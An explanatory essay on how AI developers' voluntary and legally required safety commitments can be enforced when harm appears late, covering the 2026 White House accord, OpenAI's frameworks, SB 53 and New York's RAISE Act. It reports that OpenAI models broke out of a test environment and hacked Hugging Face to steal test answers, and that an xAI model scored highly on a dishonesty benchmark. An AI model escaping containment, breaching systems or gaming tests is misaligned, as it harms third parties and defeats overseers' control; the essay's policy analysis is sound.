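# Enforcing AI developers' published safety commitments when harm appears late

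## Safety commitments, late harm and who can enforce

A published safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement of what it will do to keep its systems safe, whether or not a law requires it. A developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to hold it back if the results are bad, to monitor for misuse afterwards, or to train a chatbot to respond in a particular way when a user is in distress. The large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made many such statements since 2023, most of them voluntarily. Enforcing a commitment means holding the developer accountable for breaking it, through a fine, a court order or a payment to the people harmed.

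Enforcement is easiest when harm immediately follows a breach and the link between them is obvious. Much of the harm that people fear from AI systems may instead surface long after a model's release and have several possible causes. By then, the developer is usually still in business, with many customers and some governments relying on it.

### The kinds of commitment

Some commitments are pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to share what they learned about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, later made similar promises, as The Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Neither set of promises was legally binding.

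Sixteen companies signed another pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), at the summit in May 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks in advance, to check whether their safeguards kept the risk below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The accountability section leaves each company accountable mainly to itself, because it commits the signatories only to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign people and resources to the work.

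A second kind of commitment is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for, the thresholds it uses and the safeguards each threshold triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. A few developers had a framework before Seoul, and others wrote theirs as a result of it. A typical rule requires the developer to add stronger security and stronger filters before release if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. With each major model, the developer also publishes a system card, which reports the test results and safeguards. An outsider would look there first for signs that the company followed its own rule. Frameworks began as voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

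The remaining kind is product statements, which developers make to users in help pages, blog posts, terms of service and advertising. A developer might state that its chatbot refers people who talk of suicide to a crisis line, or describe how its parental controls work. These statements tend to be scattered and loosely worded, and few people would think of them as safety policy. But they are the ones customers are most likely to have read, so they matter in the consumer-protection suits against OpenAI.

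These kinds of commitment cover different harms, although developers use the word "safety" for all of them. A framework about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control may not mention suicidal users, so a developer could follow it fully while its chatbot spent months encouraging a teenager's self-harm. Similarly, a chatbot that responds well to people in crisis is no evidence that the company guarded its model against theft. Anyone who wants to enforce a commitment must first find one that covers the harm in question, and sometimes there isn't one.

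### The accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent pledge to the American government has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Six companies signed it with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Chief executives signed for most of them, including Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first draft came from Meta, one of the companies making the promise, and that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the same White House lunch but their companies did not sign.

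Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps, which the accord presents as layers of control. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
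2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they found.

This list does not mention users in distress. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording as "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" leaves the list open, and "alignment" could be stretched to cover a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion, but a lawyer would not want to rely on either reading.

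The accord is weak on enforcement. It has no penalties and only raises the possibility that governments may one day turn its steps into law. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four steps requires a company to publish the reports or send them to a regulator. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson, announcing it alongside him, described the commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies for deceiving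 consumers. Five days later, Trump announced that the FTC's chairman would help lead a new AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). This gives the agency a role in the arrangement, but it does not mean the FTC will bring a case against a developer.

The accord originally had no dates either. The task force and the six companies added some on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is the least firm, because the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

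Reports differ on how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Stan's description is better, because a deadline with no known consequence is binding only in the moral sense that Trump had in mind.

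Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the accord a positive step in many ways that left other questions of governance unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a large loophole in the independent assessments and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it stands to gain from stricter requirements for auditors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before.

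Even so, the December dates are of some use to an enforcer because they make part of the pledge checkable. It is easier to establish whether a company hired an external auditor by 31 December than whether its controls are "robust". If a company publicly claimed to have an auditor when it had none, a consumer or securities regulator might be able to act on the false statement. By contrast, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others accepted in Britain in the same week, include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It would be hard to say what evidence could prove a company had broken that promise, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

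### Three difficulties

Late-surfacing harm is harm that appears, or that people recognise, only some time after the model's release. A user's dependence on a chatbot may build over a year, and a flaw in a model's safeguards may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. By then the developer may have replaced the model and deleted the records of how it behaved, and the victim's legal deadline for suing may be near.

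The second difficulty is that the harm may have other causes. Someone who comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot may have been ill beforehand, and the illness may have caused both the long conversations and the harm. Epidemiologists call such a factor a confounder. The developer can argue that the harm would have happened without its product, and a victim who cannot rebut that argument fails to prove causation and loses, even if the developer plainly broke its commitment.

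The developer holds most of the evidence and continues to release models while the case proceeds. An order shutting it down would also hurt customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. The government may want the product too. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the accord Trump said "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. The developer knows that authorities in that position have reason to prefer penalties it can comfortably survive.

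These difficulties make each other worse. The longer a harm takes to appear, the more events in the victim's life could also explain it, and the more people depend on the company by then.

### Acting on the breach or on the harm

Much depends on what the enforcer has to prove. Breach-based enforcement requires proof only that the commitment was broken or false, while harm-based enforcement requires proof of an injury and its cause.

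In a hypothetical case, a developer states that its chatbot will refer any user who talks of suicide to a crisis line. In March an update makes the chatbot stop doing so in long conversations, and in November a user dies by suicide. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, could bring a breach-based case using the statement and either test results or logs from after the update. The death would make the case more urgent, but the attorney general would not have to prove what caused it and could in principle have started the case in April. If the user's family sued over the death, they would have to prove that the missing referral contributed to it, and the developer could use the user's medical history to argue otherwise.

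Breach-based enforcement thus avoids the problem of other causes and much of the problem of delay, but it has weaknesses. A broken promise to the public is not in itself unlawful, so the enforcer needs a statute that attaches a consequence to it, such as a consumer-protection act or SB 53. Penalties often go to the state, leaving the injured person with little or nothing. Breach-based enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less or to make promises too vague to break. This last problem is serious for voluntary pledges, but less so where a law requires the developer to publish a commitment and specifies what it must contain.

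Harm-based claims can succeed even if the developer promised nothing, because negligence depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. If the developer did publish a commitment, it helps the victim as evidence that the developer knew of the risk and thought a particular precaution was feasible.

The people and bodies who might act do not have the same choice between the two. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the position is roughly this:

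| Who | Breach-based action | Harm-based action |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulators | Yes, for false or misleading statements | Sometimes, where a practice causes or is likely to cause serious injury |
| State attorneys general | Yes, under consumer-protection law and, in California, SB 53 | Sometimes, for harm to the state's residents |
| Users | Seldom, since many statutes require a loss of their own | Yes |
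| Bystanders | Generally no | Yes |
| Investors | Seldom, since a claim for damages needs a financial loss | Yes, for that financial loss |
| Employees | By reporting a breach to an authority | Mainly for retaliation against themselves |

Public authorities have the most enforcement options. The FTC can act on a deceptive statement without finding an injured customer, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can do something similar when the statement misleads investors. These agencies may lack the staff or political will to bring a case, however, and a private person usually cannot force them to.

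A user who paid for a subscription because of a false safety claim may be able to recover the money under a consumer statute. They would have to prove much less than someone claiming that the product caused an illness. A bystander, such as someone whose data leaks when another company's model breaks into a system, has typically bought nothing and relied on no statement, so they have to prove injury and causation in full.

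Investors have an unusual advantage because their injury is a fall in the value of their shares, which can follow within hours of the truth coming out, however long any physical harm takes to appear. They must still show that the false statement, rather than other bad news, caused the loss. Developers that sell shares to the public try to protect themselves by describing the risks beforehand. Duball reports that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public offering.

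Employees rarely sue over a safety commitment, but they matter because they know about a breach first, often before there is any harm to sue over. Duball relays a New York Times account, based on internal emails, of OpenAI staff whose cybersecurity concerns went unheeded months before one of the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators, customers and shareholders could not have learned of those concerns from a system card.

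## Showing that a commitment was broken

Enforcement based on breach requires proof that the developer broke its commitment, and developers' frameworks often leave room to dispute this. A typical framework promise has five parts: an event that triggers the duty, a test for whether the event has happened, a safeguard the developer must then apply, a deadline, and a power to change the promise. The developer can contest any of these parts, and each needs different evidence.

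### One commitment taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a useful specimen because critics invoked its cybersecurity promise within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Version 2, dated April 2025, tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. The promise for a model with High cyber capability breaks down like this:

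| Part | What OpenAI wrote | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | OpenAI's own classification, or test results that should have led to it |
| Test | Automated evaluations before deployment, reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group | A missing or late report, or a test that could not have detected the ability |
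| Safeguard | Security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against a misaligned model | An admission in the system card, or the internal Safeguards Report |
| Deadline | Before outside release for misuse; for large-scale internal deployment in the case of misalignment | Release dates and internal usage records |
| Power to amend | OpenAI may update the framework, and may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Dated versions, and the absence of a required public notice |

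It is easiest to prove that a commitment was triggered when the developer says so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so nobody needed to argue about test scores. Without such a declaration, the trigger is harder to prove, because OpenAI treats the scores as only one input to a "holistic judgment".

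It is also much easier to show that a safeguard was missing than that it was too weak. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, but the company's leadership can overrule the group. An appendix gives examples of suitable safeguards, but OpenAI says they are not a definitive checklist.

The power to amend has limits, which a developer could also breach. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival's release, it must acknowledge the change publicly, find that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. An outsider could check for the public acknowledgement without seeing any internal document.

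### Ambiguous wording: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. In the framework's table, the safeguards column for that level requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The next column, which describes the risk, includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The concern is that a model that can both hack and work unsupervised for long periods could get past the company's own controls.

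In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous". It explained that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that this model had such autonomy.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and alleged violations of them, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and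 found no credible argument for OpenAI's position.

The critics have the better reading of the table. The risk column explains why a safeguard matters and the safeguards column sets out what OpenAI must do, so a condition on that duty belongs in the safeguards column. But OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy connects it to the tracked areas by listing a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model is also High or Critical in one of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early summary on the forum LessWrong, also added "probably" when it listed misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers.

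An enforcer might do better to accept OpenAI's reading and argue that the company broke its promise anyway. On that reading, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but treated autonomy as absent because it had too little evidence of it. Yet in the same system card OpenAI described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that a US government testing centre had seen the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

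Most of the case against OpenAI comes from its own system card. There is little dispute that the safeguard was missing, since OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use ran after the fact and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also wrote that the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which is decent evidence that the deployment was large-scale.

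In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The hack closely fits the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which is carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the newer models lack autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were.

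Johnston also thought that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The one objection he thought OpenAI could raise was that the threshold refers to zero-day exploits (attacks on previously undiscovered flaws) "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. But a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, however severe each flaw is.

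OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it labelled Astra Critical and said Astra was the first model to get that label, so it had not given it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

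On 15 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack and similar incidents, as the office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If so, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting the internal records that would settle such a dispute.

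### Promises that developers may not have performed

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three risk tiers for each except manipulation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

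Forlini describes the framework as a promise to assign every model a tier in each category. OpenAI's wording is looser, since the company says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. A system card without tiers is therefore weak evidence of a breach. An enforcer would also have to check the company's other reporting, then ask for the internal report in which OpenAI promises to document each assessment.

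The omission matters little for cyber offence, because Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical nearly word for word and OpenAI had publicly declared Astra Critical. The allegation is stronger for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category, although it does track self-improvement. In the newer document, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms, so a reader should be able to find some details of that estimate somewhere. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulation.

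Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of what followed. Asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also run further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model,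 then unannounced, from the start.

A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, so the evidence that the commitment was triggered is fairly strong, but the rest of the case is weak. As Gallagher quotes it, the promise is to evaluate and not necessarily to publish, so Google kept it if it ran the extra evaluations before launch. Dated evaluation records and the identity of the underlying model would settle whether Google kept the promise, and Google holds both. Its two replies are hard to reconcile, though, and an investigator would want to know why it ran new tests if the old ones applied.

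xAI offers the nearest thing to a clean breach. Its framework of August 2025, which arrived six months after the deadline set at Seoul, barred deployment of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's justification, as Gallagher reports it, was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models do. That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't settle what xAI promised. The enforcer needs the text: if xAI wrote the rule for all its models and made no exception for coding, the company's own number proves the breach.

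xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. This may mean that the threshold worked, or that the company tuned the model until it passed, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. SB 53 could not have reached the release of Grok Code Fast 1 in any case, because the law took effect only in January 2026. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since faced an allegation under the statute: Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* relays the Midas Project's argument that it may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency material.

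### Changed promises: Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of if-then commitments, under which the company would apply a given safeguard or pause if a model reached a given capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher objects that only the framework, which promises little, now has legal force, and not the company's more detailed promises.

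Anthropic gave both incentives and competition as reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

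None of this shows a broken promise. A company that openly withdraws a voluntary commitment, and follows it until then, has breached nothing, even if the withdrawal disappoints people who trusted it. An enforcer would have to find conduct that violated the old policy while it was in force. Karnofsky's account suggests examining the decisions in which Anthropic found that a model fell below a threshold. But pressure to reach a convenient finding does not prove that the finding was wrong, and he denies that it was.

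### Which version applies to a later harm

These changes matter more when harm appears late. Suppose that in 2027 researchers trace an influence campaign to the persuasive abilities of a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023, was in force at the time of release and tracked persuasion as a risk. In April 2025, version 2 removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to other company policies. Someone who read only version 2 would conclude that OpenAI had never made a relevant promise.

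The enforcer should normally apply the version of the commitment that was in force when the developer acted. A later amendment does not ordinarily undo an earlier breach, and a stricter version does not apply retroactively. Some promises, such as a promise to monitor for misuse, continue after release, so the enforcer has to compare each period of conduct with the version in force at the time. A claim that a statement was misleading instead depends on what the company was telling the public when the user or investor relied on the statement.

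A developer's later clarification of a commitment can make a breach harder to show. OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card about ten months after publishing the disputed wording. The explanation helps the company if it only clarified the old text, but if it changed the text, OpenAI should have made the change before the release, as the Midas Project argued. OpenAI's promise to make its meaning "more explicit in future versions" lends some support to the critics, since the company was conceding that the existing version did not express the condition clearly.

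The public text can also lag behind the version in force. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog within 30 days of a material update. Outsiders may therefore unknowingly read a superseded document for up to a month, so an enforcer should ask when each change took effect as well as when it was published.

Dated archives are a practical way to prove what a company had promised. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls the framework a "living document", and companies often take old documents off their websites. ConductAtlas (2026) records versions of OpenAI's web page for the Frontier Governance Framework, each with a timestamp and a hash, a string of characters computed from the content that changes if the content does. One entry shows that by 4 September OpenAI had removed a link to an article on the Hugging Face incident and featured a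 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra in its place. That edit is trivial, but the same method would reveal the deletion of a promise. Someone would still have to vouch for the saved copy in court, and the hash helps to show that nobody has altered it since it was saved.

### Scoring compliance from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on their compliance. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

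The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Each of those 11 zeros means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its commitment. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, and Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A point doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment either, because the researchers accepted companies' own documents and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Some indicators are also very easy to satisfy, such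 as whether the company "takes steps" to protect children. An enforcer could use the scores to decide which companies to question, but would need other evidence to prove a case.

The study's recommendations would make later enforcement easier. The study recommends that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, fit the business of the company making them, and be verifiable by the public, for example through a report six months after signing.

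A more recent scorecard shows that graders can judge a developer on more than it promised. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigning website, grades OpenAI on the memorandum it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. One term required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The website's verdict on governance was that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". For an enforcer, meeting the requirement on time fulfils the commitment, and the complaint about intent is a complaint that the memorandum required too little.

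Evidence on safety frameworks is scarcer still. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance remained limited. The Midas Project's tracker provides some of this evidence by comparing particular promises with particular releases, which is more useful to an enforcer than an average score. But the Midas Project acts as an accuser, choosing its cases and publishing its own interpretation of them, so its findings are best treated as allegations to check against the documents.

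### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had violated SB 53 but also saw a drawback to punishing it. OpenAI would be penalized for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them, while a rival with a vaguer framework and a less candid system card would face no penalty. If developers learn that lesson, enforcement will leave the public with weaker commitments and less information about whether developers keep them.

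The documents partly support this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance, and the compliance document appears softer in both cases. OpenAI's older table uses the word "require" for particular safeguards at particular levels, while its newer framework refers to "appropriate" mitigations. One would expect softer wording if lawyers drafted the compliance document with a regulator in mind. But this evidence comes from only two companies, and OpenAI's document also has to satisfy European rules, which may explain some of the difference.

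Companies were already making vague promises and abandoning them before anyone could enforce them. The non-binding White House commitments were worded so loosely that Wang and colleagues had to construct their own criteria for compliance. In July 2024, before SB 53 existed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard responsible scaling policies that became inconvenient. In 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its voluntary policy. It blamed competition, not the risk of a fine, so leaving promises unenforced would not have saved the commitment.

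Johnston instead replies that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. A company that finds a rule unworkable can amend it before the release, which is easy and tells the public what has changed. On this view, OpenAI's exposure over GPT-5.3-Codex came from its failure to fix the wording in time. This answers the claim that the law punishes ambition, but it also means that a developer may lawfully amend its plan until it commits to very little.

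Small fines also partly weaken the argument. Mowshowitz said he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid paying a few million dollars. A penalty too small to affect a release is unlikely to be the main reason a company rewrites its safety policy, although the company may still write defensively to avoid bad publicity or private lawsuits.

There is also disagreement about who should write the standards. Gallagher argues that a developer can pass any audit if it wrote its own standard and left it empty. He points to financial accounting, where an independent expert board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes too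 fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company leave out a whole subject, such as loss of control, or not say what evidence would show that it had kept its word. A law could require both without telling developers how to run their tests, and they could then no longer escape enforcement simply by promising less.

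## Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 is a partial version of such a law. It lists the subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, lets the developer decide what to promise on each, and makes the developer liable for breaking those promises. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, and the European Union achieves a similar result through a different legal approach.

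### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

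A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally.

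The framework becomes binding because the law requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. Without the words "comply with", the state could act only against a developer that published no framework or lied.

A developer may still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid changes that weaken the framework.

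A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can include these summaries in a system card. Outsiders can then compare the framework's general promises with a dated account of what the company did for a specific model, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's releases.

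SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A blog post could violate the ban, which is not limited to formal documents. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt.

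The exception covers statements, not the duty to comply. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the framework's wording differently. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed it was following the framework, it could lawfully say so. But a court that agreed with the critics' reading could still find that OpenAI had failed to comply.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a banned statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty. The clause also doesn't provide for injunctions, so a state would have to rely on other law to ask a court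 to halt a release.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, reports that lawmakers addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and adding the good-faith exception. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

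### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed changes with lawmakers before signing it on 19 December. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Public.Law's copy of the codified framework duty, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so the duty will probably not cover conduct in 2026.

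The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. It also has the same duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks, the same ban on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework with a vague paragraph on outside assessment might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

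New York also assigns oversight to a regulator. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can make rules, including rules that require more reporting or publication, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53, because lawmakers removed even a narrow power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require developers to publish evidence that they kept their promises.

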